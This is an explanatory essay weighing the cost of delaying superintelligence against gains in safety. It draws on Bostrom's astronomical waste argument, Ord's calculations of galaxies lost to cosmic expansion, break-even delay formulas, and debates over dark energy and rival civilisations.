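# Does delay matter if the future after an intelligence explosion is very long? The case for patience and the case for urgency

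## What does it mean to say that delay would cost little?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day give humanity nearly every technology that the laws of physics allow. If a civilisation with such technology could last for millions or billions of years, reaching that point ten or fifty years late would take away only a tiny fraction of its history, whereas a catastrophe on the way could take away all of it. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore think that humanity should accept a long delay in return for even a small improvement in safety. Others reply that this comparison understates the harms of delay or overstates its benefits.

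The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed it again in a 2013 blog post, also called *Astronomical waste*, and the philosopher Toby Ord calculated how much of the universe becomes unreachable each year in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The question became practical in 2026. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower progress, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

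### Basic terms

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) credits the British mathematician I. J. Good with the idea that the more intelligent AI becomes, the faster it can improve itself.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) quantifies a closely related mechanism. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year. This growth makes little difference while AI does only a small part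 of all research. Once AI contributes as much as humans do, total research effort starts to multiply each year instead of growing by a few per cent, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress to follow in less than ten years.

Researchers disagree about how soon an intelligence explosion could produce AI more competent than any human expert. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that this will happen before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent.

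Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Technological maturity means having nearly all the technologies that physics allows. A civilisation could have superintelligence for some time before it reached maturity, because research also needs laboratories, factories and experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

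An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count, even if everyone survived. In 2003, Bostrom referred to "Earth-originating intelligent life", whereas many later writers refer to humanity. The difference matters if AI systems outlive humans.

The argument also relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a woman is having an antique clock sent to her. It is worth £10,000 to her, and she expects to enjoy it for fifty years. An express courier loses one parcel in fifty, while a slower courier takes a week longer and loses one in a hundred. Leaving lateness aside, the expected value is £9,800 with the express courier and £9,900 with the slower one. A week is about 1/2,600 of fifty years, so she loses about £4 worth of enjoyment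 by waiting. This is less than the £100 she gains in expected value, so she should choose the slower courier.

### The argument

The case for patience applies the same reasoning on a far larger scale:

1. The period after technological maturity could be very long, perhaps millions or billions of years.
2. The delays that people can now influence are short by comparison: years or decades.
3. A delay of that length would therefore cost only a tiny fraction of the value of the whole period.
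4. So even a small gain in the chance of arriving safely is worth a long wait.

Bostrom and Ord claim that humanity could have a very long future, but neither says that it will. Bostrom used the lifespan of galaxies, billions of years, as the measure. Ord adds that a civilisation with independent settlements around many stars would be much harder to destroy than one on a single planet.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This is one of the longer delays under discussion that people can influence. It would last at most fourteen years, which is about 1/71,000 of a million years, or 1/71,000,000 of a billion years.

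The cost of delay is the value lost because a good state comes later, given that it comes at all. The possibility that it never comes falls under existential risk, and anyone who also includes it in the cost of delay will count the same loss twice.

The loss from delay is also small only as a proportion of the future's total value. In absolute terms it is enormous. On Bostrom's most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. That figure alone doesn't justify the greatest possible hurry, because a percentage point of existential risk is a share of the same total. The total cancels out when we compare the two losses as fractions of it, and the fraction lost to delay is far smaller.

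The break-even delay is the longest wait that a given reduction in existential risk would justify. Bostrom put it at over 10 million years for a reduction of one percentage point. This figure depends on valuing later goods roughly as much as earlier ones. Someone who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year gives a benefit a century away about a twentieth of the weight of the same benefit today, and the distant future almost none. The argument does not require utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should bring about the greatest total well-being. Bostrom points out that people who value relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty can also accept it, so long as they think that more of these goods is better and that it matters little when they occur.

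A recommendation to wait would also have to show that waiting makes the arrival of superintelligence safer, which the numbered steps leave out. Transition risk is the one-off existential risk of passing through that arrival, and safety progress is the rate at which further work lowers it. (Existential risk that builds up for each year spent waiting is called background risk, or state risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* attributes the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the phrase "transition risk" to Ord.) Without any safety progress, there would be no reason to accept even a small loss from waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology.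 If he is right, waiting can make the arrival safer, provided that people use the time for that purpose.

### Delay before the explosion and delay after it

People who debate delay may mean either of two things. One is a delay in reaching an intelligence explosion, so that superintelligence arrives later than it could have. Most of the 2026 proposals are for this kind of delay, though not all of them specify a date. For instance, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that laboratories should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

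The other kind of delay comes after an intelligence explosion, before a civilisation commits itself to a course. The civilisation might already have superintelligence but put off settling other galaxies, dividing up the resources of space, or adopting institutions that later generations could not change. Ord's calculations bear most directly on this kind of delay. They concern the affectable universe, the region that anything leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could ever reach. That region shrinks as space expands, but when Ord asks whether this gives a spacefaring civilisation cause to rush, he answers "Not really."

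If all that matters is the date on which settlement of the cosmos begins, a year's delay before the intelligence explosion matters exactly as much as a year's delay after it. The two delays differ in almost every other respect. Before the explosion, people go on dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure, and societies face existing dangers with existing tools. After it, medicine may have removed much of the harm that waiting does to people, and leaders may have far better advice. They may also have rivals who refuse to wait, and technologies that make rash acts much harder to undo. Showing that humanity could safely deliberate for a million years before leaving the galaxy would therefore not settle whether a laboratory should postpone its next model.

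Some proposals fall near the boundary. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) finds that, under many of the assumptions it tests, the best course is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

### Whose interests count

The conclusion also depends heavily on whose lives count morally. On the impersonal view, possible future lives count as well as the lives of people who already exist. On the person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who already exist or will exist whatever we do.

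That last group is smaller than it may seem, because a decision large enough to alter the course of AI would also alter when couples conceive, and so which children are born. Bostrom observed in 2003 that different decisions would lead to almost entirely different future people. So in practice, the person-affecting view comes close to counting only people who are alive now.

Suppose that humanity can build superintelligence today with a 90 per cent chance of success, or in fifty years with a 91 per cent chance, and that success would bring a very long future and a cure for ageing. Someone who takes the impersonal view should wait, because one hundredth of an immense future is worth far more than fifty years of it. Someone who takes the person-affecting view should build it today, because a forty-year-old would have to live to ninety to benefit from the later launch, and most adults now alive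 would die first. One extra percentage point of safety does not come close to making up for those deaths.

Bostrom argued in the original paper that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict, whereas a utilitarian who takes the person-affecting view has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. The 2026 paper finds that, on the person-affecting view, waiting more than a decade is seldom worthwhile. The two papers' conclusions are compatible because they rest on different views about whose well-being counts.

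Many people who now argue about AI are moved by both considerations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and in the same essay calls for slower improvement of AI models. The two considerations conflict most when the delay comes before an intelligence explosion. If superintelligence had already made people safe from ageing and disease, the same people could be alive at the end of a long period of deliberation, and the two moral views would have much more similar implications.

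### The main objections

Some critics doubt that the future would be long. If a civilisation's chance of ending stayed at even one in ten thousand per year, its expected future would be about ten thousand years, and any delay would take up a much larger share of that than of billions of years. Waiting may also be dangerous, because humanity would remain exposed to risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics without the protection that superintelligence might offer. Delay would also harm people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, though this loss looks negligible when measured against billions of years. Economists who weigh faster growth against the risk of extinction add that, if AI also lengthens lives, people could reasonably accept considerably more danger for the sake of speed.

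Another doubt is whether anyone can predict how a decision made now will affect the world in a million years. Even human extinction might not destroy all the value at stake, if AI systems outlived humanity and built a flourishing civilisation of their own. There may also be less time for reflection than a long future suggests, because decisions in the first few years after an intelligence explosion could cause lock-in, a state in which values or institutions can no longer change for a very long time. Governments and companies would have to agree on a pause and enforce it while competing with one another, and such a pause could leave the world in more danger than no pause at all.

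## How much of the reachable universe is lost for each year of waiting?

Waiting reduces the resources a civilisation could use, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach and stars burn through their fuel.

### Why galaxies move out of reach

Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies together in the Local Group. The expansion of the universe stretches the space between this group and everything further away, but does not pull the group itself apart. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, a constant "dark energy" fills space and makes the expansion accelerate, so distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

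A ship that leaves Earth at almost the speed of light covers about a light year each year, but the space ahead of it expands as it travels. On a map of the universe as it is today, a year of travel moves the ship only half a light year once space has stretched to twice its present size, and a quarter of a light year after another doubling. The steps shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite distance, even if the ship travels forever. That distance is c∫dt/a(t), taken from the date of departure to the infinite future, where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space at time t relative to today.

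Ord calculates that we could reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away if we left now. The region within that radius, called the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so more than 95 per cent of its galaxies are already beyond reach.

A ship that leaves a year later misses the first year's travel, which is worth one light year on the map. The radius therefore shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks three times as fast, by one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. Longer delays have these effects:

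| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 50 million years | 1% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All except the 55 in the Local Group |

At this rate, the proposed delay of superintelligence until 2040 would put about one part in 360 million of the affectable universe out of reach, assuming it postponed the first departure by the full fourteen years.

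The galaxies lost to a short delay are also the ones that would have taken longest to reach. Ord calculates that a civilisation expanding at a constant speed would get to half of its reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and to 99 per cent within 100 billion. Losing the most distant ones matters even less if the civilisation is unlikely to survive long enough to reach them.

The fraction lost to each year of waiting is almost the same for slower ships. A ship that maintains a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far and can reach only a thousandth of the volume. A year's delay reduces its range by a tenth of a light year out of 1.65 billion light years, which is the same fraction as before. Ord finds that this holds for speeds between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light. At lower speeds, the result depends on how galaxies are distributed around the starting point, and a ship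 slower than about 0.2 per cent of the speed of light may never leave the Milky Way.

The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes. To keep a constant speed, the ship must either keep its engines running or stop at galaxies on the way and launch again. If it relied on expansion to slow it down for arrival, it could lose up to half its range.

### The fuel that burns in the meantime

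How much the second process matters depends on which energy sources a civilisation can use. On Ord's figures, the stars in the affectable universe emit about 10⁵⁴ joules a year. If starlight were the only usable source, each year of waiting would lose at least one part in 25 billion of all remaining starlight, which could be comparable to the loss from expansion.

Stars, however, will turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole releases about 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. If a civilisation could use black holes to extract energy from just 2 per cent of all matter, leaving aside dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies, a year's starlight would be only about one part in 2.5 trillion of the usable energy. That is hundreds of times less than the loss to expansion. Nobody knows whether this is feasible on such a scale.

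### Lives lost per second

Bostrom's figures for the cost of delay sound far more alarming. They cover only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies to which the Local Group belongs, and Bostrom reaches them in a few steps:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. The energy and materials around one star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people at a time, and the supercluster 10³⁸.
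4. If each of them lived for about a century, every century of delay would forgo 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, which gives roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

Readers who doubt that a computer simulation could be a person can use Bostrom's second estimate. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives. Bostrom rejected Milan Ćirković's higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century because Ćirković assumed that a civilisation could use all the wasted energy.

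Bostrom estimates how many people the stars of the Virgo Supercluster could have supported during the delay. Unlike Ord's, his estimates don't include losses from cosmic expansion, because no galaxy in the supercluster will become unreachable for tens of billions of years. If most of the usable energy is in matter that will still be available later, a delay mainly postpones those lives and prevents far fewer of them. His assumptions are conservative about technology but less so about how much of the loss is permanent.

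### Which figure should guide a choice?

The digital estimate is about 10¹⁵ times the biological one, but the fraction lost is the same. If the supercluster would flourish for a billion years, one second is about one part in 3 × 10¹⁶ of that period, whether its inhabitants are biological or digital.

The fraction lost is the right guide when a delay would also change the value of the whole future proportionally. Ord argues that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it raised the speed of the ships, the chance of surviving until launch, or the quality of what the civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in five billion. For speed, a third of that increase would be enough, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. A pause in AI development for safety is a choice of this kind, because it is meant to improve the odds for everything that follows.

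The absolute figure matters when nothing else about the future would change. If someone could bring settlement forward by a second without affecting its safety or quality, the impersonal view would count this as a far greater benefit than almost any ordinary charity provides. The size of the future does not cancel out of this comparison, because the gain from earlier settlement is a share of the cosmic future, while the good a charity does is fixed in size.

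Both ways of counting assume that value grows in proportion to resources. Someone who thinks one flourishing galaxy would be almost as good as 20 billion has even less reason to regret the three that become unreachable each year.

### A bound from the age of the universe

Christiano reached a similar rate using much less physics. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on astronomical waste, he reasoned that the universe has existed for about ten billion years, so we should not expect natural processes to destroy more than about one part in ten billion of its potential value each year. A process that destroyed a millionth every year would have left almost nothing by now.

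Ord's results can be used to check Christiano's estimate. Light that set out at the Big Bang could eventually travel 62.9 billion light years, measured in today's distances, compared with 16.5 billion for light leaving now. The affectable universe has therefore lost about 98 per cent of its original volume in 13.8 billion years, an average loss of one part in 3.4 billion of the remaining volume each year. That is about three times Christiano's figure, which is close for an argument that uses only the age of the universe.

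The bound applies even to processes that nobody has discovered yet. It works poorly for processes that started recently, such as the acceleration of the universe's expansion, which began only about six billion years ago. It is also of little use for estimating dangers that people create, because the history of the universe before humans gives no evidence about them.

### What if dark energy is changing?

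Ord's calculation assumes that the density of dark energy stays constant, but results since 2024 from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) have cast doubt on this. DESI maps millions of galaxies, whose distribution contains a pattern of known size left by sound waves in the early universe. It uses this pattern as a ruler to measure how fast space has expanded. Cosmologists use these measurements to estimate w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, which equals −1 if the density never changes.

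*ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether dark energy is changing. In 2025, DESI's measurements, combined with observations of exploding stars and the afterglow of the Big Bang, differed by 4.2 sigma from the model in which dark energy is constant. Sigma measures how unlikely such a gap would be if the model were right, and physicists usually require 5 before they announce a discovery. Better calibration of the exploding-star data has since reduced the gap to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. Lahav and Shah equate 3.2 sigma with odds of about five to one in favour of changing dark energy, and conclude that the case is "Not Proven".

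Other work from 2026 also leaves open whether dark energy is changing. Tucker (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, combines 2,884 exploding stars in one consistent catalogue and favors changing dark energy at 2.5 or 3.1 sigma, depending on the statistical method. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) finds no evidence of change if the universe scattered more of the Big Bang's afterglow than most estimates imply. But Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

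If dark energy is weakening, each year of waiting could put less of the universe out of reach. In Lahav and Shah's illustrative model, dark energy fades so much that matter dominates the universe again in about six billion years, and the expansion slows from then on. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) notes that a permanent limit on travel exists only in an accelerating universe. If the acceleration ended for good, a ship could eventually reach any galaxy, and waiting would put none permanently out of reach. Ord warns that this extra reach might be worth less than it sounds, because matter in the most distant places might have decayed before anyone arrived.

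In a few models of weakening dark energy, the expansion eventually reverses and the universe collapses. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fit one such model to the data and calculate a total lifespan of 33 billion years, of which about 19 billion would remain. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, finds a 93.8 per cent probability of eventual collapse in another such model.

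That percentage assumes that Gialamas's simple model is correct, so it is not the chance that the real universe will collapse. It also relies on a catalogue of exploding stars that astronomers have since recalibrated, which weakened the evidence for change. Lahav and Shah find that the data do not favour the collapsing models they consider. Even if the 33-billion-year lifespan were right, a year of waiting would use up about one part in 19 billion of the time remaining.

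The case for patience would be weaker if w stayed below −1, because dark energy would grow until it tore apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms. Lahav and Shah point out that the measured value of w today is not below −1. A universe that ended this way, or by collapse, would rule out delays of many billions of years, but we would still lose very little by waiting a few decades unless the end were unexpectedly near.

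### Competition from other civilisations

Another civilisation might claim distant galaxies before anyone from Earth arrives. The economist Robin Hanson calls civilisations that expand quickly and take over what they reach "grabby aliens". Bostrom wrote in 2003 that this possibility complicates estimates covering more than the Virgo Supercluster, because the larger the region, the less certain it is that nobody else will get there first.

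Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, models two civilisations that spread at the same speed and each keep whatever they reach first. Suppose that astronomers on Earth saw a rival just starting to expand three billion light years away, and that humanity set out at once. The light they saw would be three billion years old, so the rival would already have covered much of the distance. Olson's formula implies that at 30 per cent of the speed of light, humanity would get about 55 per cent of the volume it could have had alone. At 60 per cent of the speed of light it would get 27 per cent, and at 90 per cent only 6 per cent. Faster ships help a latecomer up to a point, after which they help the rival more.

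A civilization that starts expanding late could do even worse against two rivals than against one. If both rivals were three billion light years from humanity and a quarter of the sky apart, they would block humanity's expansion in every direction if they expanded faster than about 76 per cent of the speed of light.

Delay would therefore matter more in a race. In the example where the rival travels at 90 per cent of the speed of light, it would have covered 2.7 of the three billion light years by the time anyone on Earth saw it, and would arrive about 330 million years later. Each year of waiting would use up roughly one part in 330 million of the time left to claim anything, about fifteen times the rate at which expansion removes galaxies. A fifty-year delay would still use up less than a millionth of that time.

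A delay of decades would matter much only if a rival civilisation were already almost here. That would be a remarkable coincidence, given that none has arrived in billions of years. Astronomers might get little warning, though, because a civilisation travelling at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the light that revealed it. Olson argues that expanding civilisations, if they exist, must be so rare that the nearest is almost certainly at a cosmological distance. Someone who takes the impersonal view also might not count galaxies as lost if a rival filled them with worthwhile lives.

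### Could waiting be an advantage?

In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that an advanced civilisation might choose to lie dormant for an extremely long time, which could explain why nobody has seen aliens. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer sleep of some animals.

The idea that waiting would allow more computation depends on Landauer's principle, which says that the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature. The afterglow of the Big Bang now keeps empty space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as space expands. According to Ord, it will be about a trillion times colder in 500 billion years, so the same energy could power a trillion times as much computation. The cooling stops after about 1.4 trillion years, at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Ord treats these gains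 as upper limits, since it may be impossible to build a computer that works reliably at such temperatures. The machines would also have to run extremely slowly, because every erasure warms them and they would take a long time to cool.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel disputed the hypothesis in 2019. They argued that although Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to get rid of disorder, a computer could instead transfer its disorder at any time to the large amount of matter in today's universe that is not yet fully disordered. A civilisation that did so would gain nothing by waiting for the universe to cool.

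Even if the hypothesis were right, it would favour patience in using resources much more than in securing them. Galaxies would keep moving out of reach while a civilisation lay dormant at home, and stars would keep burning unless someone stopped them. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore have reason to reach distant galaxies early and save their energy for later. This suggests that a civilisation that had already secured its galaxies could wait a very long time before deciding what to do with them, but it gives no reason to delay an intelligence explosion.

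## How much delay is a given reduction in risk worth?

Lateness and danger both take away a share of the future's value, so we can calculate how much extra safety would make up for a given delay. Suppose that humanity has a chance S of reaching technological maturity safely if it goes ahead now. Waiting d years would raise that chance to S + Δ, but each year of waiting would remove a fraction f of the future's value. If an immediate success is worth 1 and a failure is worth 0, going ahead now has an expected value of S, and waiting has an expected value of (S + Δ)(1 − fd). Waiting is better when

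(S + Δ)(1 − fd) > S

Solving for d gives the break-even delay:

d = (1/f) × Δ/(S + Δ)

The size of f depends on what the future is like. In the simplest case, the future ends on a fixed date T years from now, and every year after maturity is equally good and far better than the years before it. Each year of waiting then removes one good year out of T, so f is 1/T.

If the future would last a million years and the chance of success is 90 per cent, going ahead now gives an expected 900,000 good years. After a ten-year delay, success would bring 999,990 good years, so the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success above 90.0009 per cent. That is an increase of 0.0009 percentage points, or about one chance in 111,000. A delay that raised the chance by one percentage point would lose about nine expected good years and gain about 10,000.

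The table gives rounded figures for shorter and longer futures, assuming that success is already likely.

| Length of the future | Longest wait worth one percentage point of safety | Extra safety needed to justify a ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 0.000001 percentage points |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 0.001 percentage points |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 0.1 percentage points |
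| 1,000 years | 10 years | 1 percentage point |

If success is unlikely, raising its chance by a percentage point justifies an even longer wait. Compared with the delay in the table, raising the chance from 50 to 51 per cent is worth a delay about twice as long, and raising it from 10 to 11 per cent is worth one about nine times as long. Delay loses value only if humanity eventually succeeds, so a civilisation that will probably fail has less to lose by waiting.

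As the first row shows, Bostrom's figure of over 10 million years of delay for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is 1 per cent of a future lasting more than a billion years. If value depended on how many galaxies a civilisation reached, and one part in five billion of them moved out of reach each year, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

If the future would last a billion years, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of eventually settling space by at least about one in 100 million. It would be hard to think of a serious safety measure with a smaller expected benefit than that. Bostrom therefore exaggerated only a little when he concluded that even the slightest effect on this chance outweighs any effect on the date of settlement, and that utilitarians can replace "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" with "Minimize existential risk!"

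### The best wait is much shorter than the longest

Waiting for the whole break-even delay is no better than not waiting at all. The best time to stop waiting is when the safety gained from another year would be worth less than the loss from the extra delay, which is usually long before the break-even delay is over.

Suppose the transition risk is 10 per cent today and safety research halves it every ten years. If the future will last 10,000 years, the best wait is about 60 years. For a million-year future it is about 130 years, and for a billion-year future about 230. Making the future a thousand times longer adds only about a century to the best wait, because ten more halvings shrink the remaining risk about a thousandfold. Any background risk during the wait would shorten these times.

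Bostrom's figure of 10 million years therefore shows how valuable a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk is. Waiting that long would make sense only if safety improved extraordinarily slowly. In 2026, Bostrom described the earlier result cautiously, saying it showed that very long delays "can theoretically be impersonally optimal" if they lower existential risk.

### Does waiting shorten the future?

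The table assumes that the date of humanity's end is fixed, so each year of delay leaves one less year to enjoy. Ord examines that assumption in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws a curve whose height at any moment is the value of humanity's existence at that moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, which equals the value of an average year multiplied by the number of years. For a classical utilitarian, the height is the total happiness in the world minus the total suffering. Others might include knowledge, art or the natural environment.

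A year's delay moves the rest of the curve one year to the right and fills the gap with another year at today's height. The effect on the total area depends on how the curve ends.

Humanity's future may end on a fixed date, for instance because the sun burns out or a large asteroid hits the Earth. In that case, a year's delay adds a year at today's quality and removes one at the quality humanity would have reached by the end. If a present year is worth 1 and a late year is worth 100, the delay reduces the future's total value by 99.

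Alternatively, progress itself may cause humanity's end. Ord imagines a technology like nuclear weapons, but more destructive and easier to obtain, whose discovery inevitably leads to extinction soon afterwards. Humanity might also use up its resources too early or accumulate too much bureaucracy to survive. In these cases, a year's delay postpones the end by a year. Every later year still happens, and humanity gets one more year like the present, so the delay adds 1 and subtracts nothing. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares hurrying in this situation to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

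Ord thinks people have overlooked this problem because their models usually assume that progress continues forever. In an endless future, hurrying brings better years forward, and there is no final year to lose. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme whose organisers can keep passing the debt on forever. Past progress has made people's lives longer and richer, but this doesn't tell us whether progress will also bring humanity's end forward.

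Ord takes no position on which kind of end is more likely, but he points out that if the final years are ten times as good as present ones, hurrying is worthwhile on average when the chance of a fixed end date is above 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, a year's delay has a one-in-ten chance of losing nine units of value and a nine-in-ten chance of adding one, so the expected loss and gain are equal. If the final years are a hundred times as good, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

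Delay probably loses some value, provided that life after technological maturity would be much better than life now. But the loss is smaller than the table implies. If the chance of a fixed end date is 50 per cent, the expected loss from a year's delay falls by about half and the break-even delay roughly doubles. The case for patience is weaker with a fixed end date than with the other kind of ending, but even then a ten-year wait takes up only 0.001 per cent of a million-year future.

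This reasoning assumes that a year like the present one is worth having. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in human life would see another such year as a loss, and would have a reason to hurry even if progress brought the end closer.

The two delays also differ in how good the waiting years would be. After an intelligence explosion, people might wait in a world without ageing or poverty. Suppose a year in that world were worth 40, while a present year were still worth 1 and a late year 100. Under a fixed end date, each year of the later delay would then reduce total value by 60 instead of 99. The difference is large only for people who care mainly about how good each life is. For those who think that value grows with the number of inhabited worlds, even a perfect Earth would be worth very little compared with a settled galaxy, so the two delays would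 reduce total value by nearly the same amount.

### Four ways to change the future

Ord calls the opposite of a delay an "advancement". It is one of four simple changes to the curve, and he works out how much each would be worth. In the table, T is the length of the future, and a, m and z are the values of a present year, an average year and a final year.

| Change | What it does | Value added if the end date is fixed |
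|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Humanity reaches every later stage n years sooner | n(z − a) |
| Speed-up | All later progress runs k times as fast | T(1 − 1/k)(z − m) |
| Gain | Every later year is better by a fixed amount, g | gT |
| Enhancement | Every later year is k times as good | (k − 1)mT |

The first row does not include T, the length of the future. If the future were a thousand times longer but no better in any given year, an advancement would be worth the same, while a reduction in near-term existential risk would be worth a thousand times as much. Ord treats such a reduction like an enhancement because it multiplies the expected value of everything that follows. For example, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent increases that expected value by 1.25 per cent. He finds that in a million-year future that stays at a high level for most of its length, bringing progress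 forward by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, which he thinks would be much easier to achieve.

An advancement could still be worth a great deal in absolute terms. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion planets, so if value grows with population, a year late in that future might be a billion times as valuable as a year now. Reaching every later stage a day earlier would then be worth as much as 2.7 million years of civilisation at its present level. But a day is only one part in 365 million of a million-year future.

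Ord thinks that advancing all kinds of progress by a year might take roughly a year's work from everyone alive, and that realistic efforts might achieve a few days. Decisions about AI could have a much larger effect. If superintelligence would do most of the later research, a government that postponed it by five years might also postpone most later technology by about five years. AI policy is therefore one of the few areas where delay could cause a very large absolute loss, and it could also greatly affect the chance of survival.

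A ten-year pause, after which progress resumes at its old pace, is an advancement in reverse. A permanent restriction, by contrast, slows all later progress. If research ran 1 per cent slower forever, a civilisation would need 1,010 years to do what it could have done in 1,000, and it would fall further behind over time. The delay would stop growing at technological maturity, when the civilisation had nearly all the technologies that physics allows. If maturity was 300 years away, the restriction would delay it by about three years. A permanent ban would prevent maturity altogether, which could itself be an existential catastrophe, so no break-even delay applies to it.

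Waiting might also make the future better instead of more likely. If a ten-year delay made every later year of a million-year future more than 0.001 per cent better, it would be worthwhile even if it did not reduce risk. But Ord warns that most such improvements would happen later anyway. If a delay led people to abandon a cruel practice, for example, that would be a lasting improvement only if they would otherwise have kept the practice forever.

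### What if the future keeps improving?

If the end date is fixed and the best years come last, each year of delay removes more than an average year's share of the total value. The fraction lost per year of delay is (z − a)/(mT), where z is the value of a final year, a is the value of a present year, m is the average value per year, and T is the number of years. This fraction is close to 1/T when the final years are about as good as the average ones and much better than the present.

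Suppose that a civilisation spreads through space at a steady speed and that each new world adds a constant flow of value. The volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so the final year is four times as good as the average. Delay removes years from the end, so each year of delay loses four times as much as it would if every year were equally good. In a million-year future, reducing the risk by one percentage point would then be worth about 2,500 years of waiting instead of 10,000, which hardly affects the argument for waiting a few decades.

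Exponential growth would greatly shorten the delay that a given reduction in risk is worth. If value grew by 2 per cent every year until a fixed end date, a year's delay would make every later year about 2 per cent less valuable. One percentage point of safety would then be worth only about six months of delay, however long the future lasted. Ord notes that in this special case an advancement has the same effect as an enhancement.

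He doubts that value could grow like this for long. At 2 per cent a year, it would multiply by about 10⁸⁶ in ten thousand years. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support about a million times the value of today's entire civilisation. Growth at that rate might continue for centuries, but the case for patience concerns much longer periods, over which physical limits would force growth to slow.

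### Where the extra safety comes from

Delay would not make humanity safer if it postponed everything equally. If safety research, AI development and everything else stopped for ten years and then continued as before, humanity would face the same transition with the same preparation. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider technologies that each carry a one-off risk when people first try them, and find that changing the dates of the trials does not change the total risk. They add that if the danger in any year depends on the level of technology, slower progress can increase the total risk, because humanity spends longer at the dangerous levels.

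A pause therefore lowers the transition risk only if work on safety, or on the institutions that will govern AI, continues while the development of more capable systems slows or stops. Ord calls this kind of change "differential progress". His results are about advancing or delaying everything at once, so they do not show whether any particular example of differential progress is good.

The timing of a pause can matter as well as its length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress with pauses at different points. A month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117, which multiplies the chance of getting through safely by about 1.12. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and a pause that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good. By then the latest AI model is already dangerous, so pausing prolongs people's exposure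 to it, and new knowledge can prevent little of the remaining danger.

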